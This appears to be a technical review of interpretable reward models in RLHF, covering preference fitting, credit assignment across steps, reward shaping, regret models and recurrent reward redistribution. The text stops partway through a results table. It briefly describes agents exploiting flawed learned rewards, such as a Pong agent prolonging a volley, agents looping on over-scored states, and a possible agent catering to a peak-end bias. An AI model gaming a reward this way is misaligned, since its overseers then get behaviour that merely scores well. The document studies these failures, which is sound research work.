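# Interpretable reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback: which parts of a trajectory earn the reward

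## How reward models learn from comparisons of behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system when nobody can write a formula for the behaviour they want. People compare examples of the system's behaviour and say which they prefer. A second system, the reward model, learns to give scores that agree with those choices, and the first system then trains to earn high scores. Researchers developed the technique largely on simulated robots and video games, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. For today's language models, RLHF is one part of post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

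Each human choice applies to a whole clip. When someone watches two clips of a walking robot and prefers the first, the label does not record whether the long stride, the upright posture or the recovery from a stumble decided the choice. The reward model still has to score every step, because the robot trains on step-by-step scores. How the model divides credit among the steps affects what the robot learns to do, and examining that division is the obvious way to find out what the model rewards.

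### Agents, returns and the missing reward

A reinforcement-learning agent acts over a sequence of steps. At each step it receives the state of its environment, such as joint angles or the pixels on a screen, chooses an action using a rule called its policy, and receives a number called the reward. The whole sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and a contiguous part of it is a segment. The return of a trajectory or segment is the sum of its rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) includes a discount factor in that sum, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With a factor of 1, the return is the plain total. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

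Reinforcement learning requires a reward function. In a video game, the score can serve as one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks with no obvious reward function. The function would have to be computed from the robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on a rough approximation may learn to earn the reward without doing the task. A person could in principle score the agent's actions directly, but these reinforcement learning systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The alternative is to have people judge a small sample of behaviour, fit a function to their judgements, and use that function to score the rest.

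Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at once. In the first, the policy acted and trained on the reward model's current scores. In the second, the system cut pairs of segments from the resulting trajectories and showed them to a person as clips one to two seconds long. In the third, the system kept refitting the reward model to all the comparisons so far. The person could pick either clip, call them equally good, or say they couldn't be compared, in which case the pair wasn't used. Most of the judges were contractors given a one- or two-sentence description of the task, and they took three to five seconds on average to answer.

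With about 700 comparisons per task, agents came close to matching ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. Agents learned a good deal on most of the games, but with human labels the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge. The most persuasive result came from a task for which no reward function existed. After 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a one-legged simulated robot could do repeated backflips and land upright.

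The team used short clips as a compromise between single frames and longer clips. Single frames would have needed many more comparisons for the same result, and a person would have spent a while working out what was happening in each one. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame, so the team chose the shortest length at which viewing time grew in proportion to length. Clips make better use of people's time than single frames, but each label covers many steps at once, which makes it hard to tell which steps earned the preference.

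### From choices to numbers

The reward model is usually a neural network that takes a state $s_t$ and an action $a_t$ and returns a number $\hat r(s_t, a_t)$. For a segment $A$, write $\hat R(A)$ for the sum of these numbers over its steps. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns two such sums into a probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat R(A)}}{e^{\hat R(A)} + e^{\hat R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(A) - \hat R(B))}}$$

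The probability that $A$ is preferred depends only on the difference between the two sums. It is one half when the sums are equal and approaches 1 as $A$'s sum rises further above the other. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, in that the gap in points between two players gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

Fitting means choosing the network's parameters so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. The standard measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the labelled pairs:

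$$L = -\sum_{(A,B,\mu)} \Big[ \mu \log P(A \succ B) + (1-\mu) \log P(B \succ A) \Big]$$

Here $\mu$ is 1 if the person chose $A$, 0 if they chose $B$, and one half for a tie.

If the model currently gives the four-step segment $A$ the step rewards 0, 0, 3, 0 and the four-step segment $B$ the step rewards 1, 1, 0, 0, their returns are 3 and 2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers $A$ is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. The pair adds about 0.31 to the loss if the person chooses $A$ and about 1.31 if the person chooses $B$, which leaves a larger error for training to correct.

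Suppose the person chose $A$. The derivative of the loss with respect to each of $A$'s four step rewards is $-(1 - 0.73)$, so this comparison pushes all of $A$'s step rewards up equally and all of $B$'s down equally. The label contains no information about the third step in particular. A network can learn to reward steps differently only because it applies the same function to thousands of segments. As Kaufmann and colleagues describe it, state-action pairs that appear often in preferred segments end up with high rewards. Many other sets of step rewards would fit the same label equally well, so the 3 in the example is only one possible explanation of the preference.

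Christiano and colleagues changed the basic method in a few ways. They trained several reward networks on resampled data and averaged their normalised outputs. They mostly asked people about the pairs on which those networks disagreed most, which helped less than one might hope and hurt on some tasks. They also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which lowers the prediction in the example from 0.73 to about 0.71. This adjustment matters more when one clip is plainly better, because people still make occasional mistakes on such pairs, and the unadjusted formula gives those mistakes so little probability that they can distort the fit.

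### Two assumptions about the person

The formula rests on two assumptions about how people judge behaviour. The first is that each step has a value that depends only on the state and action at that step, which makes the reward Markovian. The second is that the evaluator adds up these values with equal weight, regardless of when a step occurs in the clip or how dramatic it is.

Both assumptions are conveniences, and the 2017 work relaxed the first. Its Atari reward model took the last four frames as input, since a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving, and a footnote suggests a recurrent network for rewards that depend on the whole history. According to another footnote, using an undiscounted sum treats the evaluator as indifferent to when things happen within the clip.

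*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) drops the standard model's assumptions that the reward at each step depends only on the current state and action, and that every step counts equally. The state often leaves out something the task depends on. People also watch a clip in order, so an early event can affect how they judge a later one, and psychological work suggests that remarkable moments strongly influence human judgement. *Preference Transformer* therefore lets the reward depend on everything up to that step, and gives each step an importance weight as well as a reward. Setting every weight to 1 and ignoring the history gives the standard model.

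In the example, suppose the third step of $A$ makes such a strong impression on the evaluator that it counts double. $A$ now totals 6 against $B$'s 2, and the probability of choosing $A$ rises from 0.73 to 0.98. A standard reward model gives every step equal weight, so it cannot separate how good a step is from how much it influenced the choice. When fitted to this evaluator's choices, it will tend to rate the third step as worth 6. A policy trained on that reward will pursue similar steps more strongly than the evaluator's own valuation warrants.

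### A language model's response as a trajectory

The same terms apply to a written answer. The state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the new state includes that token. The finished response is a trajectory, and a sentence in it is a segment. In practice, most developers ignore this structure when they train reward models. People compare two complete responses, and the reward model gives each response a single score, computed from the model's internal state at the last token. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra output layer. Lambert therefore describes the usual set-up as a single-step problem, with the prompt as the state and the entire response as one action.

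In the robotics set-up, the score is a sum of step rewards, so one can read off the reward for each step. A standard language reward model gives only a total, which makes it much harder to tell which parts of a response earned the reward. Some reward models score each step of a chain of reasoning, but they need labels for the individual steps, and comparing whole responses avoids that labelling work.

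### Attributions

An attribution divides a predicted return or preference among parts of the trajectory. The standard sum of step rewards already provides an attribution. In the example, all of $A$'s return comes from its third step. $A$'s return exceeds $B$'s by 1, which is the 3 from that step minus 1 for each of $B$'s first two steps.

This attribution is built into the model, because the model computes its output from the same numbers that make up the explanation. Importance weights like those Kim and colleagues use are also built in, as are the branches of a decision-tree reward function. The other approach is to train whatever model works and compute an attribution afterwards. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) does this with gradient saliency maps, which show how much the predicted reward rises or falls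 with a small change in each input feature.

A built-in attribution is guaranteed to be accurate only for the last stage of the reward calculation, so it is not automatically more trustworthy than one computed after training. If the reward at step four comes from a network that takes in steps one to four, a large number at step four may be due to something at step one. A built-in reward of 3 also does not show why the network arrived at 3. Attributions computed after training work on existing models, but they may describe the model badly. Kaufmann and colleagues found work on interpretability in RLHF "quite sparse" and mostly confined to tree models.

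### Four yardsticks

Researchers assess reward models and their attributions in several ways, and a method can do well on one measure and poorly on the next.

The easiest measure to compute is accuracy on held-out preferences. The researcher sets some comparisons aside before training, then counts how often the model gives the higher score to the option the person chose. This tests only which option has the higher total reward. In the example, any step rewards that give $A$ a higher total than $B$ count as correct, whether they place the credit on the third step or the first, and whether the predicted probability is 0.51 or 0.99.

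Measuring a reward model's error against known step rewards directly tests how it divides reward among the steps of a trajectory, but the experimenter must know the task's true reward. Experimenters usually take a simulated task, hide its reward function from the learner, and have a program answer the comparisons in place of a person by always preferring the segment with the higher true return. They can then compare the learned rewards with the true ones. This comparison must account for scale, because doubling every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Kaufmann and colleagues describe distance measures that treat reward functions that differ only in this way as identical. This error can't be measured for real human preferences, because the true reward is unknown.

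An attribution is faithful if it matches what actually changes the model's output when parts of the input change. If we replace the third step of $A$ with a step that the model scores at 0, and the other scores stay the same, $A$'s return drops to 0 and the predicted preference for it falls from 0.73 to about 0.12, as the attribution implied. If the prediction had barely moved, the attribution would have been wrong about the model. Faithfulness does not involve the person, so an attribution can describe a badly mistaken reward model with perfect accuracy, which is what makes it useful for finding the model's mistakes.

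The last way to evaluate a learned reward is to train a policy on it and add up the true reward that policy collects. Where no true reward exists, people judge the policy's behaviour instead. This measure comes closest to what users care about, but it takes the most resources and is the hardest to interpret, since a poor policy may result from the reinforcement-learning algorithm rather than the learned reward. A learned reward can also predict held-out preferences well and still train a bad policy, which Tien and colleagues call reward misidentification.

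In an early experiment with Pong, Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the beginning of training, and the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to win any, so it kept up the same volley indefinitely. The policy had reached situations that the early comparisons did not cover, where the reward model captured only part of what mattered. The original training loop addresses this by collecting new comparisons throughout training.

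For language models, *RewardBench 2* (2025) compares reward models' scores on a preference benchmark with the quality of the policies they train. Low scores roughly predicted poor policies. Among higher scores, the benchmark was poor at predicting which reward models would train better policies, and those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about equal quality. When the reward model and the policy started from different base models, even the top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy.

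A policy can also perform well when the learned reward is inaccurate at individual steps. In the 2017 experiments, simulated robots did slightly better when trained on a reward learned from 1,400 synthetic comparisons than when trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues tentatively suggest that the learned reward is easier to learn from because it gives credit to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. On one task, a four-legged walker, human labels worked better than synthetic ones, apparently because the instructions asked people to favour a robot that stood upright. These differences from the true reward count as errors at individual steps, but they help the policy learn.

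## Why preference labels leave step-by-step rewards undetermined

In the earlier example, segment $A$ had step rewards 0, 0, 3, 0. If each step had a reward of 0.75 instead, $A$ would still total 3, so the predicted probability that a person prefers it to $B$ would stay at 0.73 and the loss wouldn't change. But the credit would be spread evenly over the four steps instead of going entirely to the third. Asking more people to compare $A$ and $B$ wouldn't help to decide between these two sets of rewards.

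Importance weights add to the ambiguity because doubling a step's weight and halving its reward does not change the prediction. Some methods for language models use this ambiguity to move reward between words while keeping the total fixed.

### How overlapping segments help

Comparisons that involve other segments can rule out some of the candidates. Suppose a task has $n$ distinct kinds of step, where a kind is a particular action in a particular state. Let $r$ be the vector of their $n$ rewards, and let $c_A$ be the vector that counts how often each kind occurs in $A$. The return of $A$ is then $c_A \cdot r$, and the predicted preference between $A$ and $B$ depends only on

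$$(c_A - c_B) \cdot r$$

Segment $A$ consists of steps of kinds $w$, $x$, $y$ and $z$, in that order. Another segment, $A'$, has the same steps, except that a second $w$ replaces $y$. The rewards of the shared steps cancel, so the comparison depends only on the reward of $y$ minus the reward of $w$. With the original rewards, this difference is 3, and people should choose $A$ about 95% of the time. With a reward of 0.75 for every step, the difference is 0, and they should choose each segment equally often. Enough preference labels for this one pair therefore rule out the uniform rewards.

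In general, the count differences of all the compared pairs form the rows of a matrix $D$, and the labels only give information about $Dr$. If a vector $v$ satisfies $Dv = 0$, the rewards $r$ and $r + v$ predict the same probability for every pair. The number of linearly independent vectors $v$ that satisfy this equation is $n$ minus the rank of $D$. More labels on the same pairs don't reduce this number, but pairs that combine the steps in new ways can. For example, if every clip that contains a stumble also contains exactly one recovery, the labels can't determine how to divide the credit between the stumble and the recovery.

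A real robot rarely repeats a step exactly, so counting steps has limited use. If the reward is a weighted sum of a few measured features, totals of those features replace the counts, and a modest number of varied comparisons can determine all the weights. Comparisons constrain a large neural network much less. It gives similar rewards to similar steps, but how it divides the reward among steps depends on its architecture and training as well as the labels.

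### Constants and shaping

Adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step is especially hard to detect from preference labels. It raises the return of a clip with $L$ steps by $cL$, so the increase cancels when the two clips being compared have the same length.

Adding the same constant to every step's reward doesn't change which policy is best in a task that always lasts the same number of steps, since every policy gains the same amount. But it can reverse the objective of a task that may end early. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a grid in which each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. If we add 2 to every reward, each step has a reward of 1, and the best policy is to avoid the goal forever.

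Potential-based shaping is less obvious. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add to each step's reward the potential of the state it leads to minus the potential of the state it leaves:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 1$, the potentials of all the intermediate states cancel when we add up a segment that runs from $s_0$ to $s_L$:

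$$R'(A) = R(A) + \Phi(s_L) - \Phi(s_0)$$

A comparison between two segments stays the same whenever the potential changes by the same amount in both, for instance when they share a start state and an end state.

The change from 0, 0, 3, 0 to four rewards of 0.75 is an example of shaping. If $A$ passes through five different states with potentials 0, 0.75, 1.5, −0.75 and 0, shaping adds 0.75, 0.75, −2.25 and 0.75 to the original rewards, which makes each of them 0.75. A 1999 theorem shows that shaping never changes which policies are optimal. Two reward functions can therefore make the same behaviour optimal in every state while dividing $A$'s return among its steps in completely different ways. A shorter clip can reveal the difference. A clip that stops after $A$'s second step gains 1.5 from these potentials, and that gain doesn't cancel when the clip is compared with one whose potential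 stays constant.

### What unlimited comparisons can settle

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which reward functions would remain possible after unlimited data. They assume a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions, a known discount factor, and people whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a known level of noise. With unlimited comparisons of each pair, the learner knows the exact probability of each choice.

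If people compare fragments of every length, those probabilities determine the reward of every step that can occur. This result depends on allowing comparisons such as a single step against an empty fragment, which reveals that step's reward. If people compare only complete trajectories from the task's starting states, the probabilities do not reveal shaping whose potential is the same at every starting state, and they do not determine the rewards of steps that no trajectory can reach. Real datasets fall between these cases, and Skalse and colleagues do not settle what happens when fragments have a minimum or maximum length.

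The positive result depends on people making mistakes, meaning that they sometimes prefer the trajectory with the lower return. Someone who always picks the higher return shows only which return is higher, so a gap of 1 looks the same as a gap of 3. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, mistakes become rarer as the gap grows, so the error rate reveals the size of the gap. Many other patterns of human error would not reveal it.

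Knowing only how outcomes rank may not be enough even to find the best policy. In an example from Knox and colleagues, an agent chooses between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. The gamble is better if the win is worth 11 but worse if it is worth 9. A person who ranks the three outcomes without error gives the same ranking in both cases.

### Whether people add up rewards

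The argument so far assumes that the evaluator compares returns, which Knox and colleagues doubt. In their grid, where each step has a reward of −1, a two-step clip that moves towards the goal and a two-step clip that moves away from it both have a return of −2. The standard model therefore predicts an even split, although most people would presumably choose the clip that approaches the goal.

Their alternative is that people judge regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best that was possible. Let $V^*(s)$ be the return that an optimal policy would collect from state $s$ onwards. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment is

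$$\text{regret}(A) = V^*(s_0) - \big[R(A) + V^*(s_L)\big]$$

and the difference in regret replaces the difference in return in the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose both clips start five steps from the goal, so that $V^*(s_0) = -5$. The clip that approaches the goal ends three steps away and has a regret of $-5 - (-2 - 3) = 0$. The other ends seven steps away and has a regret of $-5 - (-2 - 7) = 4$. The predicted probability of choosing the first clip rises from 0.5 to 0.98.

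To find out which model describes people better, the team built a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the episode. The van loses 1 per step on ordinary road and 2 on brick road, while a coin adds 1 and a roadblock subtracts 1. Participants recruited online learned these values as dollar amounts, practised driving the van, and then each judged 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments. Because the researchers had set and taught these values, they knew the true reward for each step, which is rare when the judges are human. They recruited 143 people, dropped 58 who did poorly on a comprehension test and 35 who at some point preferred hitting a sheep, and kept 1,812 preferences from the other 50.

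The researchers put the true rewards into each model, fitted only a scaling factor, and measured the cross-entropy loss on held-out choices. Guessing 50-50 gives a loss of 0.69. The standard model, which they call partial return, had a loss of 0.62, and the regret model had a loss of 0.57. The geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to people's actual choices was therefore about 0.54 for partial return and 0.57 for regret.

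Regret describes these people's preferences better, but neither model predicts them well. How much better regret does also depends on which pairs people saw, and the team deliberately included many on which the two models disagree. That selection less easily explains a separate finding that, among pairs with the same difference in return, participants still tended to favour the segment that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of about 0.3.

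The team also learned rewards from the human choices and then computed the best policy for each learned reward. Trained on the first 1,437 preferences, the standard model produced policies worse than random driving, so the researchers collected more pairs to help it. With the full dataset, both the standard and regret models led to near-optimal driving. When the researchers split the data into batches of roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often.

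These results come from one small grid, where a computer can work out $V^*$ exactly. The regret model also assumes that people recognise optimal behaviour and that they prefer a good decision to a lucky outcome. Knox and colleagues expect the first assumption to fail more often where the evaluator has less expertise. They made the delivery game hard enough that participants would often not know the best route, so they did not test the regret model under ideal conditions.

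### When the learned reward is an advantage

The regret of a segment is a sum over its steps, and each term has a familiar name in reinforcement learning. An action's advantage is how much better it is than what the policy would usually do in that state. Measured against an optimal policy, it is

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ and behaving optimally afterwards. The best action scores 0 and every other action scores below 0. A step's regret is its optimal advantage with the sign reversed.

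Under the regret model, the probability of a preference therefore has the standard form, with $A^*$ in place of $r$. Fitting the usual reward model to such choices produces a network whose step scores approximate the optimal advantage, even though they are usually called rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) examines the consequences of treating these scores as rewards.

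The two readings, as rewards and as advantages, give very different attributions. Suppose the delivery van takes the shortest route to its destination over ordinary road and arrives on the third step. Its rewards are −1, −1 and 50, with the payoff on arrival. Its optimal advantages are 0, 0 and 0, because advantages show where the agent went wrong and the van made no mistake. If it had first driven one cell in the wrong direction, that step would have had an advantage of −2, for the wasted move and the move back. Someone who reads the advantages as rewards would conclude that arriving is worth nothing.

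Shaping the reward with $V^*$ as the potential gives the optimal advantage. Shaping with any potential $\Phi$ lowers both $V^*(s)$ and $Q^*(s,a)$ by $\Phi(s)$, so the optimal advantage doesn't change. If people judge by regret, every shaped version of the true reward therefore predicts the same choices, and we can't tell the versions apart however much preference data we collect.

In the 2022 paper, Knox and colleagues prove that regret preferences are "identifiable" and that partial-return preferences in general are not. By "identifiable" they mean that unlimited labels lead to a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one, not to the true step rewards. Their negative result for partial return doesn't contradict Skalse's positive one, because it concerns cases that the theorem about fragments of every length excludes: error-free labels, equal-length segments in tasks that can end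 early, and one-step segments with an unknown discount factor.

Using an exact optimal advantage as a reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged and makes learning easier, because the immediate reward already shows which action is best. In the 2023 simulations, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with the learned advantage than with the true reward. The 2017 robots that did slightly better with learned rewards had labels from a program that compared true returns, so the same explanation doesn't fit them.

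A learned advantage has errors, and the most dangerous is in the constant that preference labels leave undetermined. If the scores are slightly too high, the agent may find a loop of states with a positive total and go round it forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will end the episode even when it should carry on. Knox and colleagues tested this explanation on 1,080 runs in 90 small gridworlds, with synthetic regret-based preferences. In 75 runs, using the scores as rewards gave a different result from taking the highest-scoring action in each state, and the explanation correctly predicted which approach would do better in 73 of them. If segments can continue past the end of an episode, with a reward of 0 for each extra step, the constant no longer cancels, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

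The 2023 paper applies the same interpretation to language models. Chatbot developers who use the single-step set-up don't explain why they ignore later turns of the conversation. If a reply's score is an advantage, it already accounts for later turns, and the procedure makes sense without changing the code. The score then measures how close the reply comes to the best available reply to that prompt, so scores for different prompts don't show which conversation went better.

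Comparing whole trajectories is one way to avoid the disagreement about human judgement, because the two models agree when both segments start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses whole trajectories partly to limit the damage from a wrong model of the person. But shaping also cancels in these comparisons, so they provide the least information about individual steps.

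### Training on segments without trusting the steps

If preference labels determine a segment's total much better than its individual step scores, a policy might learn more from the totals. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) adopts the regret view and fits an advantage function to segment preferences in the usual way. It then trains the policy to imitate the recorded segments, with more weight on those whose total advantage is high. Every action in a segment gets the same weight, so the policy learns from the segment's total and not from the individual step scores.

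They compared segment weights with a version that weights each action by its own step score. On ten simulated robot-arm tasks with 500 preferences, segment weights led to 78% success, and step weights to 63% or 67% depending on the type of network. With 50 preferences, segment weights led to 51–52% success and step weights to 40–44%. In another test, they trained one advantage function on 64-step segments and then used it to weight progressively shorter pieces. Success fell from 78% with 64-step pieces to 64% with eight-step pieces. The step scores were useful when added together but much less reliable individually.

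The data favoured PAWS because they came from four policies of different skill, so good actions tended to occur together. Taranovic and colleagues expect step weights to do better when quality varies from one action to the next. Most of the labels came from an expert policy's own action probabilities, which assumes that the labeller judges actions by their advantages. In a small test with ten human labellers, the better version of PAWS reached 86% success on a door-opening task, against 77% for the best competing method, but on a button-pressing task the difference was within the margin of error. PAWS also can't identify which actions in a segment earned the preference, because it treats decisive and irrelevant actions alike.

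*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) trains a policy without a reward model. Several evaluators compare the same pair of segments, and the method inverts the Bradley-Terry formula to convert their vote share into an estimated difference in return. For example, 73% in favour gives a difference of about 1. The policy learns directly from these differences. In most settings across simulated robot control and language-model training, the method outperformed three others that also need no reward model, and its lead grew with the length of the task. It performed worse when segments were too short or too long.

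They object to the regret model because evaluators may not know what the optimal policy would do. They assume instead that people add up the rewards in the clip and then estimate how well the agent would do from there. The evaluator needs to know less under this model, but it ignores where the clip began. An agent that starts next to the goal gets credit for its position, whereas the regret model would subtract the value of that position. Knox and colleagues had tried a similar model, which used the value of the final state under optimal play and did not correct for the start. The rewards it learned from the delivery data were never better than those learned with the regret model.

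Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) redefine regret for language models in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. At each step of a chain of reasoning, regret is the best result achievable from that point minus the result expected if the policy that wrote the text continues. They argue that people judge unfinished reasoning by imagining how it will continue and what the writer could have done instead. They report consistent gains on mathematical reasoning and human-preference benchmarks. These gains don't establish that annotators think this way, and the argument for it rests mainly on psychology research and constructed examples.

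In the analysis by Kim, Cho and colleagues, as in reward shaping, an optimal policy is compatible with many sets of step rewards that differ by a function of the text so far. When people compare two complete answers to one prompt and training treats each answer as a single action, this function adds the same amount to both and cancels out. When each step gets its own reward, however, the function changes those rewards, and a method that maximises reward has to specify or estimate it. Regret removes the function from the calculation, so the researchers can train on intermediate steps without determining the reward for each one.

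## Step rewards recovered from whole-trajectory scores by recurrent networks

Some of this ambiguity disappears if people score each trajectory instead of comparing pairs. Adding 2 to the reward for every step makes no difference in comparisons between 100-step trajectories, but it makes every predicted score 200 too high, so training will correct it. A score is still only a total, and how the model divides it among the steps depends on the other trajectories in the data and on the model's design.

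Recurrent networks suit this problem because they can take earlier events into account. They process a trajectory one step at a time and carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Researchers first used them to divide a trajectory's total reward among its steps in tasks without human judges. They wanted to speed up training when the reward comes late.

### Redistributing a delayed reward

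Some tasks give a reward only at the end of an episode (one complete run of the task), so standard algorithms need a lot of experience to learn which early actions mattered. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proposed moving the reward to the steps that contributed to it. They train a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it stores, to predict the return of the whole episode at every step. The reward for a step is the change in the prediction from the previous step. If the starting value is 0 and the predictions after four steps are 0, 1, 1 and 4, the step rewards are 0, 1, 0 and 3, which add up to the last prediction.

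The method adds any error in the last prediction as an extra reward at the end of the episode, so each episode keeps its true return. Every policy then has the same expected return as before, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues call return equivalence, and the best policies stay the same. Return equivalence holds however the reward is divided within an episode, so it isn't evidence that a particular division is right.

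The redistributed rewards are also meant to differ from the ones the environment pays. In the ideal case, the average reward for a step is

$$q(s_t, a_t) - q(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

where $q(s_t, a_t)$ is the return the agent can expect for the episode after taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. Suppose an agent must collect a key before a treasure is worth anything. Picking up the key raises the expected return, so that step gets credit even though the environment pays nothing for it. In the Atari game Bowling, with the score withheld until the end, the method moved reward to the actions that steered the ball into the pins.

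A network can predict returns well without identifying what caused them. If the last frame of a game shows the score, the network can predict the return from that frame alone, and the actions that raised the score may get no credit. To prevent this "explaining away", the team gave the network the changes between successive steps as input. Prediction errors are another problem, because any unwarranted jump in the prediction becomes a spurious reward.

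On three artificial tasks with long delays, RUDDER learned much faster than the standard methods. On 52 Atari games, adding RUDDER to a common policy-training algorithm gave a higher average score than the algorithm alone on 29 games and a lower one on 23, with the clearest gains where rewards came late. The paper lists very long sequences as a weakness, and on Atari the LSTM was trained on chunks of 500 frames.

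### A trajectory as a bag of unlabelled steps

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, used LSTMs to recover the step rewards behind an evaluator's score. They assume that the evaluator watches a trajectory in order and that earlier events can change the value of later ones. The score of a trajectory $\xi$ with $T$ steps is

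$$G(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t)$$

Here $h$ is a hidden state that starts at a fixed value $h_0$, and $\delta$ is the rule that updates it after each step. If $R$ does not depend on $h$, the reward is Markovian and the equation becomes the usual sum. Otherwise, the same action in the same place can earn 0 or 1 depending on $h$.

The hidden state can represent something in the world that the evaluator can see but the recorded state leaves out, such as whether the agent has the key or which manoeuvre a gymnast has reached in a routine. It can also represent something in the evaluator, such as the changing mood of a household robot's owner or the peak-end rule, a bias that leads people to judge an experience largely by its most intense moment and its ending.

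The mathematics is the same in all these cases, so a good fit does not show whether the memory belongs to the task or to the person. The difference affects what we should train an agent to do. A holiday-planning agent trained on ratings with a peak-end bias might neglect most of the trip to make the last day excellent. Early and colleagues ask whether an agent should learn to satisfy such biases, but leave the question open.

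The equation doesn't allow the hidden state to influence what happens next in the environment. The model can therefore represent a key that makes a treasure valuable, but if the key also opens a door, the recorded state has to include the key.

Early and colleagues recognised this as a case of multiple instance learning, in which training examples are bags of instances and only the bags have labels. Here a trajectory is a bag, its steps are the instances, and its score is the label. The model learns by minimising the squared difference between the true score and the sum of its predicted step rewards.

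Memory makes it even less certain how a trajectory's score should be divided among its steps than with a Markovian reward. If every trajectory lasts 100 steps, a model could keep a running total in its hidden state and output all of it as the reward for step 100. The squared error would be zero because every predicted score would be correct, even though nearly every step reward would be wrong. Whether training leads to a more sensible division depends on how the model produces its step rewards.

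### Four ways to produce the step rewards

Early and colleagues compared four designs. Each has a feature extractor, which turns a state and action into a list of features, and a head network, which turns its input into a single number.

In the baseline, the head network computes a reward from each step's features alone, and the model adds up the rewards. This is the standard Markovian reward model, trained on scores instead of comparisons.

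The embedding-space LSTM processes the whole trajectory and passes only its final hidden state to the head network, which predicts the score. This existing design doesn't produce step rewards, so the team added a way to extract them. They pass the hidden state after each step to the head network, treat the output as a partial return, and subtract the previous partial return to get that step's reward.

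The embedding-space LSTM uses the same arithmetic as RUDDER, but it is trained only on its final output, whereas RUDDER trains its network to make a prediction at every step. Nothing in the LSTM's training requires its earlier outputs to make sense as partial returns.

The instance-space LSTM corrects this by treating the head network's output at each step as that step's reward. The model adds up these rewards to predict the score, so training adjusts them directly. However, the hidden state must contain everything the head network needs, including the agent's current position.

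The last design adds a skip connection, which passes the current step's features directly to the head network alongside the hidden state. The hidden state can then specialise in information from earlier steps.

A preliminary test on artificial data shows when memory is necessary. Each step contained a number and the position of a switch, and the reward was the number if the switch was on and 0 otherwise. The baseline did well on this version. In another version, each step showed only whether the switch had been pressed, so the model had to keep track of whether it was on. The baseline failed there because a single step no longer showed the switch's position.

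### Good scores from bad step rewards

The main experiments used five simulated tasks. In four of them, an agent moves around a square for 100 steps, and the recorded state contains only its position:

- In Timer, each step in a treasure zone is worth −1 for the first 50 steps of the episode and +1 afterwards.
- In Moving, each step in the treasure zone is worth +1, but the zone slides from side to side.
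- In Key, the treasure zone is worth nothing until the agent has visited another zone to collect a key, and +1 per step after that.
- In Charger, each step in a charging zone adds 0.02 to a charge level, up to a maximum of 1, and each step in the treasure zone is worth the current charge.

The fifth task is a modified version of Lunar Lander, a standard spacecraft simulation. The craft has to spend 50 steps on a landing pad, then take off and hover until step 500.

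A program computed every score from the true rewards. For each of the four simpler tasks, the researchers generated random behaviour and selected 5,000 trajectories with a wide range of outcomes. The 9,762 Lunar Lander trajectories came from agents that had trained on the true reward. Each LSTM had a hidden state of two numbers, because the researchers knew two were enough for these tasks.

The table gives the mean squared error on unseen trajectories, first for the score of the whole trajectory and then for the individual step rewards. The tasks have different scales, so the numbers can be compared only within a row.

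| Task | Independent steps | Embedding-space LSTM | Instance-space LSTM | LSTM with skip connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | 130.8 / 0.217 | 3.151 / 101.8 | 7.313 / 0.263 | 0.605 / 0.073 |
| Moving | 22.24 / 0.068 | 13.04 / 3.033 | 11.13 / 0.069 | 5.307 / 0.026 |
| Key | 7.764 / 0.011 | 0.360 / 0.010 | 0.488 / 0.002 | 0.391 / 0.001 |
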